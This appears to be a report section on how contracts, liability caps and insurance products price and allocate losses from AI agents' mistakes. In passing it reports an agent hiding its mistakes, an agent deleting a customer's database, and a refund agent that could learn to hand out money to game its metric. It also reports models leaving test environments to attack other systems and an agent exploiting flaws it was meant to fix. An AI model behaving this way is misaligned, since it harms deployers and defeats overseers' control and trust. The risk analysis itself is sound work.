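Uptime is easy to promise because software can record it at little cost and both sides can check the record. Accuracy is harder to promise because someone has to judge whether the agent did its job correctly, and it takes many checks to measure how often rare mistakes happen. Suppose a vendor promises no more than one wrong refund in 1,000, and the deployer checks 1,000 refunds at random and treats three or more mistakes as a breach. A vendor whose error rate is exactly at the promised limit would fail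 this test about 8% of the time by chance. A vendor with twice that rate would fail only about 32% of the time.

A sample of 20,000 refunds, with 30 or more mistakes counting as a breach, works much better. The first vendor would fail about 2% of the time and the second about 95%. But if each check costs $2, the larger sample costs $40,000, a third of what the deployer pays for the agent in a year.

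Some kinds of behaviour are much easier to check than others. Software can log every tool an agent uses and compare the log with a list of permitted tools, so a vendor could more easily promise that an agent will use only those tools than that its work will be correct. The vendor would find it harder to promise that the agent will report its own errors honestly, because checking this would mean finding the errors it didn't report.

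### Paying for resolved cases

Some vendors of customer-service agents charge for each case the agent resolves. Such a vendor earns nothing when the agent gives up, whereas one that charges by usage earns as much from a useless answer as from a good one. Charging by result therefore gives the vendor a direct reason to make the agent more capable, but a much weaker reason to make it careful.

Suppose the vendor charges $1 for a resolved case, and a human would cost the deployer $6. With one difficult kind of request, the agent makes a mistake in 1 case out of 50, and each mistake costs the deployer $400. Mistakes therefore add an expected $8 per case, so the agent costs the deployer $9 and a human would be cheaper. But the vendor earns $1 whenever the case appears to be resolved, so it wants the agent to try.

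Refunding the $1 after a mistake would hardly change this, because the vendor would still keep 98 cents per case on average. If the vendor had to pay the $400, it would expect to lose $7 on each of these cases, so it would have the agent pass them to a human. It would still let the agent handle easier requests, such as those where the agent makes only one mistake in 1,000, because it would expect to pay 40 cents on each and keep 60.

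The contract also has to settle who decides that a case is resolved. The simplest rule is to count a conversation as resolved if the customer doesn't ask for a human. That rule would have counted Jake Moffatt's conversation with the Air Canada chatbot, because he got an answer and bought the tickets, even though the answer was wrong. A better rule might wait 30 days to see whether the customer comes back. Moffatt applied for the reduced fare six days after using the chatbot, so a 30-day wait could have caught the mistake, but only if someone had connected his application with the earlier chat.

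The vendor could instead use its own AI model to judge whether each conversation resolved the case, but it would be assessing its own work. If the deployer's staff decide, the deployer saves $1 each time they call a case unresolved. Surveying customers would avoid both conflicts of interest, but many won't respond.

A vendor could also raise its count of resolved cases without helping anybody, such as by making it so hard to reach a human that customers give up. An agent that can issue refunds could settle most complaints by giving people money, spending $50 of the deployer's funds to earn the vendor $1. If the vendor trains the agent to maximise resolved cases, the agent may learn to do this without anyone planning it, which would be reward hacking.

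A vendor can also guarantee a minimum success rate and return part of its fee if the agent falls short. Such a guarantee has the same measurement problems, and an average success rate doesn't show how costly the failures are. If the vendor risks only its fee, the guarantee gives it no more reason to prevent a $2 million loss than a 12-month cap does.

### The argument over caps

Vendors have good reasons to limit what they owe. One deployer may use a model to draft birthday messages while another uses it to move money, and both may pay the same price. The vendor often can't tell how much damage a mistake would do, but the deployer can, and the deployer also decides what the agent is allowed to access. If the vendor paid for every loss, deployers would have less reason to restrict permissions or keep backups.

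Removing the cap would also expose vendors to the adverse selection that insurers face. A vendor that couldn't tell careful customers from risky ones would have to raise everyone's price, and the careful ones would probably leave. With a cap, each customer mostly bears its own risk and can decide how much to spend on reducing it.

A vendor with capped liability can still lose a lot from a mistake if the deployer leaves. If the deployer would have stayed another five years, the vendor loses $600,000 in fees, five times the cap. Anthropic lets customers leave at any time. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, a customer that had committed to a minimum amount of spending had to pay the rest of that amount if it left early, unless it left for a reason such as a material breach by OpenAI. A wrong output might not count as a breach, since OpenAI never promised that outputs would be right.

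The main argument against the vendors is that a deployer can't change the model. A deployer can require approval for deletions and limit an agent's access, but it can do much less about an agent that hides its mistakes, as the Replit agent did. The developer could reduce that tendency for all its customers with one fix, which might be worthwhile even if it bore only 1% of their losses. If the developer supplies its outputs "as is", it may bear none of those losses under the contract.

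Both sides seem right about different failures. The deployer should probably pay when it gave the agent access that the job didn't need, and the developer should probably pay when the agent violated a clear limit or misreported what it had done. Many failures, including the PocketOS deletion, involve both, so dividing costs this way would require good logs and a way to settle disagreements.

A vendor and a deployer could negotiate a better contract. In the earlier example, the vendor could spend $5,000 to rule out a $2 million mistake that has a 1-in-100 chance of happening each year. A liability cap just above $500,000, a little over four times the annual fee, would make the repair worthwhile for the vendor. The vendor would want at least $3,800 more a year to accept that cap. The deployer would gain up to $18,800 a year, the expected loss it now bears. Any price increase between those two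 figures would leave both companies better off, and the agent would be safer.

Large customers may well make bargains like this. Anthropic's terms allow amendments that both sides sign. But Microsoft treats the terms of its customer agreement as confidential, and companies rarely publish the contracts they negotiate, so outsiders can't easily tell how often customers win higher caps or what they pay for them. Standard terms are easier to count. ConductAtlas classifies OpenAI's exceptions to its cap as a type of clause that it finds on 281 (82%) of the 343 platforms it tracks. The category is loose, though, and also includes a telehealth company's disclaimer about websites it links to. The count suggests that clauses limiting liability are very common, but it doesn't show how high the caps are.

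Smaller customers usually accept the standard terms with a click, and a $120,000 contract may not justify much time with lawyers. Even a customer that can negotiate has to know what to ask for. It can easily imagine a deleted database and ask for a higher cap to cover that loss. But it is much less likely to ask for protection against an agent that misreports one task in 10,000, because the customer may never discover the errors.

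## What insurance policies for AI agents cover and exclude

A deployer that loses $2 million through an agent's mistake but can recover at most a year's fees from the vendor will turn to its own insurance. Most companies chose their policies before they used any agents. Until recently, those policies seldom mentioned AI, so a claim depended on wording insurers had written for other kinds of accident.

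### Where an agent's mistake fits

Commercial general liability insurance pays when a business injures somebody or damages their property. A second part of the policy, Coverage B, pays for "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and some copyright claims. This insurance might pay if a warehouse robot ran into a visitor. It wouldn't pay if an AI agent quoted a wrong fare or invented a refund, because neither error causes an injury or damages property. The standard form doesn't count electronic data as tangible property, so the insurance usually wouldn't pay for a deleted database either.

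Technology errors-and-omissions insurance (tech E&O) covers companies that sell technology when customers claim that it failed them. The law firm Ropes & Gray considers it more relevant to agents' mistakes than cyber insurance, but warns that insurers didn't draft its wording for language models, whose answers vary by chance. It may also be the wrong policy for a company that only deploys an agent, such as a bank whose agent sends the bank's own money to the wrong place, because the bank hasn't sold technology to a customer.

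Most cyber policies pay only if there has been a security event such as a break-in. Directors' and officers' insurance covers executives accused of running the company badly, perhaps by exaggerating to investors what its AI can do. Chubb, a large insurer, tells risk managers that an AI incident may trigger cyber, crime, media, directors', general liability and technology errors-and-omissions policies at once. The policyholder may then have to wait while its insurers argue over which should pay.

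Lawyers call insurance cover for AI "silent" when the policy neither names AI nor excludes it. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares it with "silent cyber" twenty years ago, when insurers realised that their ordinary policies covered hacking losses they had never priced. They responded by excluding those losses and selling separate cyber policies. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurance start-up Testudo, told S&P Global that traditional insurers were now paying AI claims while "silently covering a risk that they don't really understand". Lewin-Smith has a commercial interest in this criticism, because Testudo sells explicit AI cover. But silent cover does create moral hazard, and an insurer that never asks about agents can't offset it with a discount for safer ones.

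A tech insurance policy can pay much less for AI losses than the policyholder expects. A policy with a $5 million limit might pay only $25,000 for them, according to a broker in Armilla's *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a republished Financial Times article. Armilla's *Your AI product passed technical due diligence* adds that a tech policy's exclusion for contractual liability may leave a vendor's indemnities uninsured. A vendor that promised to cover outsiders' claims against a developer, as Microsoft's and OpenAI's terms require, might then have to pay those claims itself.

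### The exclusion forms of 2026

Most US general liability insurers build their policies on standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 ISO introduced three optional forms that an insurer can attach to a policy. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from a trade association of insurance agents, explains what each one removes:

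- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI.
- CG 40 48 removes only the personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from a separate policy that covers a company's products and completed work.

The forms define generative AI as a machine-based system, trained on data, that can create content or responses, including code. Almost any agent built on a language model fits that definition.

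These forms remove less coverage for a typical user of AI agents than the headlines suggest, because general liability insurance rarely covered purely financial losses anyway. They matter more to a company whose chatbot defames somebody or contributes to a suicide, or whose AI controls machinery.

W. R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion rules out more of agents' ordinary mistakes because the insurer wrote it for errors and omissions (E&O) policies, as well as for directors' and fiduciary cover. According to Policyholder Pulse, a law blog, it excludes claims over any use, deployment or development of AI, over statements about AI, over breaches of AI laws, and over demands to investigate or monitor AI risks. Berkley's definition of AI also covers far more than generative AI.

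Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers have also asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI damage from general liability policies, and regulators approved more than 80% of those requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, which cites The Information. Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 policy forms that insurers filed between January and 21 April. Of these, 38% were exclusions, twice the share that extended cover. That figure includes exclusions of every kind, though the analysts called generative AI a "very big topic".

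Insurers may have permission to use an exclusion without using it. Lewin-Smith had predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt the ISO forms immediately, but in May, The Legal Intelligencer's *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (2026) noted that some had not. Jergler's *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that in August the insurance lawyer Alana McMullin still saw the growing number of filings as a sign that adoption was likely to follow.

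### What "arising out of" takes away

All three ISO forms exclude harm "arising out of" generative AI, and Berkley uses the same phrase. Many US courts read this phrase to require only a loose causal connection. Suppose a shop's AI agent orders the wrong floor polish, an employee applies it, and a customer slips. An insurer could argue that the injury arose out of the agent's order, even though the polish and the employee were the immediate causes, and refuse to pay a claim that general liability insurance would otherwise cover.

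Some exclusions apply even when AI didn't cause the loss. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes one that removes cover for claims "in any way involving any actual or alleged use of generative artificial intelligence". An engineer who miscalculates a load and then asks a chatbot to correct the report's grammar might lose cover for the miscalculation. Because the exclusion includes "alleged" use, an insurer can also rely on a plaintiff's allegation that AI was used before anyone has established that it was. The exclusion applies only to AI that the insured company itself used, so a supplier's chatbot shouldn't trigger it.

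Courts also tend to interpret unclear exclusions against the insurer that wrote them. Lyons expects new disputes over what coverage these forms remove. A case in which a supermarket's cleaning robot bumps into a shopper would be a good test, because the robot may create a "response" to its surroundings without producing what most people would call content.

An exclusion can give a company more reason to fix its agent, because the company then bears losses that silent cover would have paid. But it doesn't help the company find out what to fix. An uninsured vendor with few assets may also be unable to compensate the people its agent harms. A sweeping exclusion may also discourage companies from keeping detailed logs of what their agents did, since those logs could cause them to lose cover.

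### Armilla and the fall from 95% to 85%

Several insurers now sell affirmative coverage, meaning policies whose terms list AI losses and the conditions for payment. Armilla launched one in April 2025, backed by Lloyd's insurers led by Chaucer. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the policy was for US companies, covered them worldwide, and would pay claims over hallucinations, a gradual decline in performance, and other mechanical failures. It is liability insurance, so it pays only after somebody outside the company makes a claim.

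Besides that claim, the AI must have performed worse than the insurer expected when it assessed the system, Armilla explained at the launch. The company's example was a chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95% to 85%.

Suppose a chatbot answers 10,000 questions a month, and one in a hundred of its wrong answers leads to a claim of $800, about what Air Canada had to pay. At 95% accuracy, it gives 500 wrong answers a month, which lead to five claims and cost its owner $4,000. The policy pays none of this, because 95% is the expected accuracy. If accuracy falls to 85%, the chatbot gives 1,500 wrong answers, which lead to 15 claims and cost $12,000. The policy can then pay, and depending on its wording, it might cover the whole $12,000 or only the $8,000 above the usual level.

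A second chatbot has been right 80% of the time since its owner bought the policy. It causes 20 claims a month, costing $16,000. Although it is the worse of the two chatbots, its owner gets nothing because its accuracy has not fallen since the policy began.

This trigger gives the insurer a strong reason to want the model to stay accurate. Armilla's chief executive said the company estimates how likely a model is to deteriorate and pays if it does, so a model that stays accurate should cost less to insure. But the policy may also create moral hazard: the owner has less reason to keep the chatbot accurate because the insurer now bears the extra $8,000 if it gets worse.

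The trigger doesn't reward a better baseline, but it preserves the owner's existing incentive to improve. If the owner raises accuracy from 95% to 97%, its claims fall from five a month to three and it keeps the $1,600 it saves. Under full insurance against every wrong answer, the insurer would have kept that saving. The insurers can encourage a better baseline only by choosing whom to cover. Chaucer said it would refuse systems it judged too prone to breakdown, which should keep out the worst of them but gives the owner of an acceptable agent no reason to make it a good one. An agent that has always misreported one task in 10,000 would also pass as stable.

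Armilla has since broadened the cover. Its announcement (Armilla, 2026) lists wrong decisions by agents, improper use of tools, failures to pass a problem to a human, leaks of private data, and damage to other people's property. Each policy includes a certification of the AI system. Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* gives limits of $25 million per company and $5 million per model, so a company that relies on a single model could claim at most $5 million.

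At least some of this cover still depends on performance thresholds. In one of Armilla's illustrations, a procurement firm's agent falls below an agreed level of ordering accuracy and sends clients' orders to the wrong suppliers, and the policy pays the clients' extra costs. In another, a retailer's chatbot begins to quote a refund policy that doesn't exist, and Armilla mentions no performance threshold. Some kinds of claim may therefore no longer require proof that the agent's performance declined, depending on the policy's wording.

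### A warranty for the buyer

Armilla also backs warranties that pay an agent's buyer when the agent misses a promised standard. Buyers normally have to sue the vendor to reach its errors and omissions (E&O) cover, but they don't have to sue before a warranty pays (Weldon, 2025, *Chatbots Can Go Awry. Is There an Insurance Hedge for That?*).

One80 Intermediaries' *AI Software Performance Warranty Sample Term Sheet* (2024) describes an early warranty that pays at most the model's annual cost, for a premium of 3% to 5% of the subscription. For an agent that costs $120,000 a year, the buyer would pay $3,600 to $6,000 and could recover up to $120,000. That is 6% of a $2 million loss, the same as under a liability cap of 12 months' fees, though the buyer wouldn't need to show that the vendor had broken its contract. Armilla's assessment cost another $10,000 to $20,000, which several buyers of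 the same model could share.

The buyer had to notify the vendor and give it time to repair the model before claiming. The warranty excluded failures caused by cyberattacks or adversarial attacks, which would probably include instructions hidden in a web page. It also excluded downtime, use outside the agreed purpose, and data that was incomplete or misleading compared with the test data. Most importantly for agents, it excluded any change by the vendor that altered the model's performance. A vendor that updates its agent every week could void the warranty within days of the assessment. Armilla's later liability policy lists drift as a covered cause, so these terms may not apply to it.

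### Munich Re's guarantees

The reinsurer Munich Re has insured AI performance since 2018, when it wrote a policy for a fraud-detection model. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the three parts of its aiSure range. The first backs a vendor's guarantee to its customers, the second pays for a company's own losses when the AI it uses underperforms, and the third covers lawsuits over discrimination and similar harms.

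The cover for a company's own losses pays for harm that liability insurance doesn't cover. Munich Re gives the example of a carmaker that uses AI for its final quality checks. If the AI's error rate rises above an agreed threshold and the carmaker ships substandard cars, it can claim even if nobody sues it. PocketOS might have wanted cover like this for its missing reservations. But it would have needed an agreed measure of how often Cursor's agent failed, and one catastrophic deletion might not have raised that rate much.

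The vendor and its customer choose what to guarantee, and the insurer sets a premium for it. They can also choose a threshold so strict that a single error triggers a payment. For example, Munich Re suggests that a vendor could guarantee that its model will catch every fraudulent transaction, and the insurer would pay for each one the model missed.

The Bermuda insurer Mosaic sells aiSure-backed cover to developers and vendors, with limits up to €15 million. The cover pays when a system misses an accuracy target that the vendor agreed with its customer, The Royal Gazette reports. Outages, data breaches and negligent deployment fall under the vendor's cyber and tech policies instead, according to Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re*.

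Munich Re sets the premium by the quality of the model as well as its stability. It examines how the developer built the model and uses records of past performance to estimate how likely the model is to fall short. If two vendors both guarantee 95% accuracy, the one whose model usually reaches 99% should pay less than the one whose model usually reaches 96%. This pricing rewards a better baseline, which Armilla's trigger alone doesn't do. It requires a representative performance record, which is easier to get for a fraud detector that makes the same decision millions of times than for an agent that plans each job from scratch.

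### Cover that one mistake can trigger

Testudo's policy can pay out even if the AI's accuracy has not fallen. It covers five kinds of third-party claim over what generative AI produces: financial loss, defamation or intellectual property infringement, bodily injury, property damage, and accidental disclosure of protected information. For financial loss, the policy refers to negligent acts, errors and misstatements, so one wrong answer could be enough, even if the chatbot's error rate is no higher than usual. The limit is $9.25 million per policyholder, according to Atrium, one of the insurers behind Testudo.

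Before its launch, Testudo said it wouldn't require "invasive, time-consuming audits", according to Big "I". This is close to how Schwarcz and Wolff predicted insurers would behave. Testudo also planned not to cover AI developers or the vendors who adapt their models, on the grounds that tech E&O policies already covered them. Its customers would therefore be companies that deploy other people's AI and can't retrain it.

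The policy is "claims-made", so the company's insurer at the time of the claim pays, even if the mistake happened earlier. A company whose agent gives bad advice in 2026 may need cover in 2028, when the client finds out. That could give an insurer some influence, because a company worried about old mistakes can't easily let its policy lapse. Legal costs also commonly reduce the limit in generative AI policies, according to Founder Shield, a broker. If a company with a $1 million limit spends $400,000 defending a case, only $600,000 remains for damages.

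AIUC's policy for ElevenLabs, which covers hallucinations and data leaks, apparently doesn't require a fall in accuracy for a claim either. Businesses use ElevenLabs's platform to run agents for support, sales and scheduling, and ElevenLabs (2026) said that these agents and their actions could now be insured like any other employee. According to Fortune (2025), AIUC's insurance could cover mistakes such as a finance assistant misquoting tax information or a sales agent exposing personal details.

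AIUC has advertised policies covering up to $50 million in losses, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. Whether it will insure an agent, and at what price, depends on the agent's AIUC-1 results, according to Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025). Unlike Testudo, AIUC deals with the vendor, which can change the agent for all its customers. If the discount is large enough, AIUC's approach should therefore improve reliability more than Testudo's, even when both companies' policies cover the same mistake.

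HSB, part of the Munich Re group, designed its cover for small businesses that lose protection under the ISO exclusions. The policy pays for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. HSB's examples include a cleaning robot that hits a customer, a faulty AI system that sets off a sprinkler, and marketing text that copies someone else's work. A wrong refund would probably fall outside all three categories, as it did under the original general liability policy.

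HSB sells this cover only through other insurers, which add it to their business policies once regulators approve, according to Coverager's *HSB introduces AI liability insurance for small businesses*. That may bring AI cover to many companies that would never buy a specialist policy. But a small shop's premium is too low to pay for testing its chatbot, so the cover mainly compensates people for accidents.

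### Harbor's combination of monitoring and cover

Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, announced in October 2026 that it had raised $10 million from investors. Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026) describes a platform that finds every agent a company runs, measures each one's risk, and checks its decisions against the company's own rules. The platform blocks any decision that breaks those rules before the agent can act on it. Harbor measures the risk again whenever the model, tools or data change, then insures the company against the remaining risk.

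Of these products, Harbor's comes closest to what supporters of insurance hope for. It avoids the weakness of the 2024 warranty, since a change to the agent prompts a new measurement instead of ending the cover. But Harbor can block only what the company's rules prohibit. If no rule covers deleting a storage volume in a test environment, the deletion could go through. Blocking a bad decision also doesn't make the agent less likely to attempt another, so a deployer could become safer without any developer improving a model.

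The products differ most in whether an ordinary mistake is enough and in whose losses they cover.

| Cover | Can one mistake at the usual error rate trigger it? | Whose losses it covers | What the buyer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armilla liability policy | No, where an agreed performance measure applies | Outsiders' | Submit each system for technical review |
| Munich Re aiSure | Only if the guarantee allows no errors | Customers', outsiders' or the buyer's own | Supply records of past performance |
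| Testudo | Yes | Outsiders' | No lengthy audit |
| AIUC | Apparently | Those the agent harms | Pass tests against AIUC-1 |
| HSB | Yes, for injury, damage or advertising claims | Outsiders' | Hold a policy with a partner insurer |
| Harbor | Apparently | The deployer's | Run agents under its monitoring |

### When a company's own agent breaks in

Cyber insurers have mostly kept AI within their policies. Weldon notes that AXA XL, for instance, added an endorsement for generative AI that covers liability for breaking rules such as the EU AI Act. Insurers began reviewing their policy wording in the summer of 2026, after models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had left their test environments and attacked other companies' systems.

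*As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal that draws on analysts and eight industry executives, names MSIG, QBE and Beazley among the insurers that were reviewing and adapting their policies. Most insurers were clarifying how existing terms apply to AI, and relatively few were adding exclusions. QBE said its cyber policy still covers the loss if an AI failure leads to a conventional cyber incident. Beazley said it was developing new cover.

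A company that an agent breaks into is probably covered, because somebody else's software entered its network without permission, as in any other hack. The insurer could still dispute the claim if the policy defines an attacker as a person or requires malicious intent.

Claiming is harder for the agent's owner. Reuters gives the example of a company that lets an agent into its network to repair security flaws. The agent exploits one of the flaws, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data. There is no outside attacker, and the company gave the agent its access, so the event may not count as an attack. The closest comparison might be a policy that covers data theft by employees, but its wording would have to make clear whether software can be a disloyal employee.

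An agent's failure may not count as an insured error either. If a vendor supplied the agent and customers sue over the exposed data, the vendor can claim for the error on its technology errors and omissions (E&O) policy. A company that ran the agent only on its own systems may not be able to, because it provided no service to anyone and the cost of restoring its systems isn't a claim by an outsider. Some insurers may classify a costly decision by an agent "acting as designed" as a non-cyber event, and some are discussing exclusions for such decisions. The phrase fits agents poorly because they can do things nobody designed them to do, as when Cursor's agent deleted PocketOS's database.

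Armilla and Chaucer have tried to settle in advance which insurer pays for a loss. Their joint product Vanguard AI, which Armilla (2026) announced in February, combines Chaucer's cyber and tech policies with Armilla's liability policy. Chaucer pays for breaches, outages and failed technology services, while Armilla pays when an AI's behaviour caused harm and no cyber event occurred. If a loss falls under both policies, agreed rules divide it by type of harm, which should spare the policyholder a dispute between the insurers. Armilla's part still covers only claims by third parties.

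Another start-up, Klaimee, says its cover applies when an agent acts on its own, according to Coverager's *Klaimee raises $5.5 million*. To claim, customers may have to show that nobody told the agent to do what it did, which again requires a good log. In California, they could have to argue to their insurer that the agent acted on its own, even though AB 316 prevents them from using that as a defence against the victim.

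## Whether insurers can tell a reliable agent from an unreliable one

An insurer can offer a discount for a reliable agent only if it can recognise one. Car insurers use records of millions of crashes to tell which drivers are safer. Insurers of AI agents have few claims to study, and most of the public cases concern other uses of AI, so some insurers want to test the agents directly.

### What the loss records contain

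Sasha Romanosky, who documented cyber insurers' crude pricing, has also studied AI losses with a RAND colleague, Celine Robinson. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) describes their September report, *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*. They examined 713 public incidents involving generative AI, of which 599 (84%) were misinformation or deepfakes. Of the 249 lawsuits they examined, 150 (60%) concerned intellectual property or how developers had trained their models.

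Insurers can learn little from deepfake incidents and copyright suits about how often a refund agent makes mistakes. A deepfake usually does what its maker wanted, and a copyright suit over training data doesn't depend on whether the model makes errors. Excluding both leaves 114 incidents and 99 lawsuits covering all other kinds of harm from generative AI. In *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, Sellers (2026) points out that companies that deploy AI barely appear in the data yet.

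Other researchers get very different totals. *Smart Systems, Blind Spots*, by Hill and Pocock, was a joint project of the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, MIT and the start-up Testudo. According to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026), it counted more than 700 US lawsuits over generative AI from 2020 to 2025, with filings up 137% in the last year. Patent and copyright claims made up about 23% of those cases, compared with RAND's 60% for intellectual property and training. Trout and colleagues filtered a George Washington University database and kept only 173 suits from 2023 to 2025, but also cite about 800 suits by US consumers in 2025 alone. The totals depend heavily on what each team counts as an AI case. Lawsuits are clearly increasing, but an insurer can't tell from that increase which agents to avoid.

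Insurers' private records may not help much more. Allianz Commercial said in November that AI would not yet rank among the top 20 causes of loss in commercial insurers' claims data, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Allianz* (2026), a copy of the company's press release. The AI claims Allianz is tracking include car accidents blamed on faulty safety systems and shareholders' suits over misleading statements about AI. Allianz thinks the true losses are larger, partly because insurers may record a loss as cyber, crime or product liability when AI's role is hard to identify.

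Insurers may already face adverse selection. In a survey by the Geneva Association (2026), an insurance research group, companies that used generative AI heavily or had already suffered a serious AI incident tended to be more interested in cover. An insurer that can measure use can easily charge heavy users more. But if past incidents reflect carelessness that the insurer can't see, its customers will be riskier than it expects.

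### Incidents per unit of use

Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* (2026) reports that the insurance broker WTW found AI incidents rose by about 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. Incidents can increase simply because people use AI more, so AIUC tried to build an AI equivalent of deaths per mile driven. Its index of incidents grew about 3.8-fold from 2023 to 2025, while its index of usage grew about 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

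The incident index averages four series: reports in a public incident database, lawsuits, disclosures by OpenAI and disclosures by Anthropic. The companies' disclosures include accounts that Anthropic banned and content that both companies reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Much of the index therefore measures how people misuse AI and how actively the developers police them, not how often an agent gets a job wrong. The usage index is also broad. It combines how many people use ChatGPT and Gemini, how many messages they send, how much text models process, and how much businesses spend on access to models.

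To check whether the result depended on any one series, AIUC left out each in turn. Each time, incidents per unit of use in 2025 were between 11% and 31% of their 2023 level. The trend reversed only when AIUC left out both the public database and the lawsuits, partly because the companies' disclosures have gaps for 2023. Trout and colleagues still consider the data too noisy, and the period they cover too short, for strong conclusions.

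Delays and changing press coverage could also make the latest year look safer than it was. A mistake made in 2025 may not lead to a lawsuit until 2027. The public database relies on news coverage and voluntary reports, and journalists may no longer report a chatbot's wrong answer.

An 80% fall is also hard to reconcile with Rabanser and colleagues' finding that reliability improved only slightly while agents became much more capable. Part of the explanation may be that people have learned which jobs to give AI, as Trout and colleagues suggest. If so, incidents could become more frequent again when companies give agents unfamiliar jobs.

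Even if the estimate is right, it is an average for the whole technology, so an insurer can't use it to tell which of two refund agents is safer. It does support charging by use, since a company whose agent does ten times as much work will probably have more failures even if its revenue and staff stay the same.

### Why old claims mislead

Suppose an insurer uses claims from 2025 to price a policy for 2027. If agents keep improving at the pace Trout and colleagues report, by 2027 they will be able to do tasks 64 times as long as they could in 2025, and their owners will probably have given them access to more money and data.

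The cost of a mistake can change too. Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline about C$800, while Wolf River Electric says it lost contracts worth tens of millions of dollars because of Google's AI search feature. If agents make 80% fewer mistakes per task but the average mistake becomes ten times as expensive, the expected loss per task doubles. An insurer that noticed only the falling error rate would lower its premiums when it should raise them.

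An average of past claims also doesn't show differences between AI systems of the same age. When researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from several developers' models of similar capability, the results varied widely. Trout and colleagues attribute most of the variation to the developers' safeguards. If an insurer charged every developer the industry average, those with better safeguards would pay no less.

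Insurers can still use old claims to estimate what a known kind of mistake costs, since a leaked medical record may do the same damage whether an employee or an agent leaked it. To estimate how often a particular agent would leak one, an insurer needs more recent evidence about that agent.

### Pricing from tests and usage records

Trout and colleagues propose a formula that combines tests of the agent with records of how much work it does:

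Premium = severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × shared risk ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the average cost of a failure, probability is the chance of failure per task, and exposure is the number of tasks. The next three terms adjust the price for the agent's design and safeguards, the industry it works in, and the risk that one fault affects many customers at once.

The agent that does 200,000 tasks a year, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $400 failure, has an expected annual loss of $80,000. Suppose the insurer applies a multiplier of 0.9 for the agent's safeguards and 1.2 for its slightly risky industry, adds 10% for shared risk, and wants a 10% profit margin. The premium is $80,000 × 0.9 × 1.2 × 1.1 ÷ 0.9 = $105,600. If tests show that the $30,000 fix has halved the failure rate, the premium falls to $52,800, a saving well above the cost of the fix.

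A conventional discount might not cover the cost of the fix. Cyber insurers routinely take up to 25% off premiums for excellent security, which would be worth $26,400 here, slightly less than the fix costs. Nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports, and a discount that large would be worth $42,240.

The insurer would run the agent on realistic tasks to estimate how likely it is to fail. It would estimate how bad a failure could be through red teaming, in which experts try to make the agent leak data or move money. It could measure exposure by the number of requests the agent sends to its underlying model, much as some vehicle insurers track driving.

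If mistakes are rare, an insurer can need about 20,000 trials to tell a good agent from a slightly worse one, as can a deployer checking a vendor's promised error rate. Running that many trials may be practical if software can simulate the customers and check the answers. It would be much harder for an agent that gives legal advice, because a lawyer might have to read every answer.

Trout and colleagues would supplement the tests with questions about the agent and the people in charge of it. An underwriter might ask whether the agent recommends actions or carries them out, how often staff overrule it, and who is responsible for its risks. One useful question is whether the company follows the "rule of two", which allows an agent at most two of three powers: reading untrusted material, seeing private data, and communicating with outsiders or making important internal changes. An agent with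 all three could read a malicious email, look up a customer's details and send them to the attacker.

Insurers would also set premiums by how well a vendor's safeguards work. Some defences against hidden instructions rely on recognising an attack, so an inventive enough attacker can get past them. Others separate the agent's instructions from the data it reads, which gives a firmer guarantee. An insurer that asks only whether the vendor has a defence would treat both kinds the same.

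### Charging for the worst outcomes

Two agents can have the same expected loss but pose very different risks to an insurer. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, add a charge for rare, large losses:

*P* = (1 + *θ*) × E[*L*] + *λ* × CVaR₉₅(*L*)

*P* is the premium and E[*L*] is the expected loss. *θ* is a loading, a percentage added to the expected loss. CVaR₉₅ (conditional value at risk) is the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes, and *λ* is the rate the insurer charges on it.

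Suppose a refund agent and a database agent each have an expected loss of $50,000 a year. The refund agent makes many small mistakes, and its losses in the worst 5% of years average $200,000. The database agent rarely goes wrong but can do great damage, so its worst 5% of years average $900,000. With *θ* at 0.3 and *λ* at 0.05:

- The refund agent pays 1.3 × $50,000 + 0.05 × $200,000 = $75,000.
- The database agent pays 1.3 × $50,000 + 0.05 × $900,000 = $110,000.

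An insurer that relied on a few years of claims would probably misjudge which agent is safer. Outside its worst 5% of years, the database agent loses about $5,300 a year on average, compared with about $42,000 for the refund agent. The database agent has an 86% chance of going three years without one of its worst years, which would make it look safer than the refund agent.

Under the formula, a vendor also pays a lower premium if it limits the damage from a failure. If a way to undo deletions cut the database agent's worst-5% average to $200,000 and changed nothing else, its expected loss would fall to $15,000 and its premium to $29,500, saving the vendor $80,500 a year. A contract that caps the vendor's liability at 12 months' fees might not give it this incentive.

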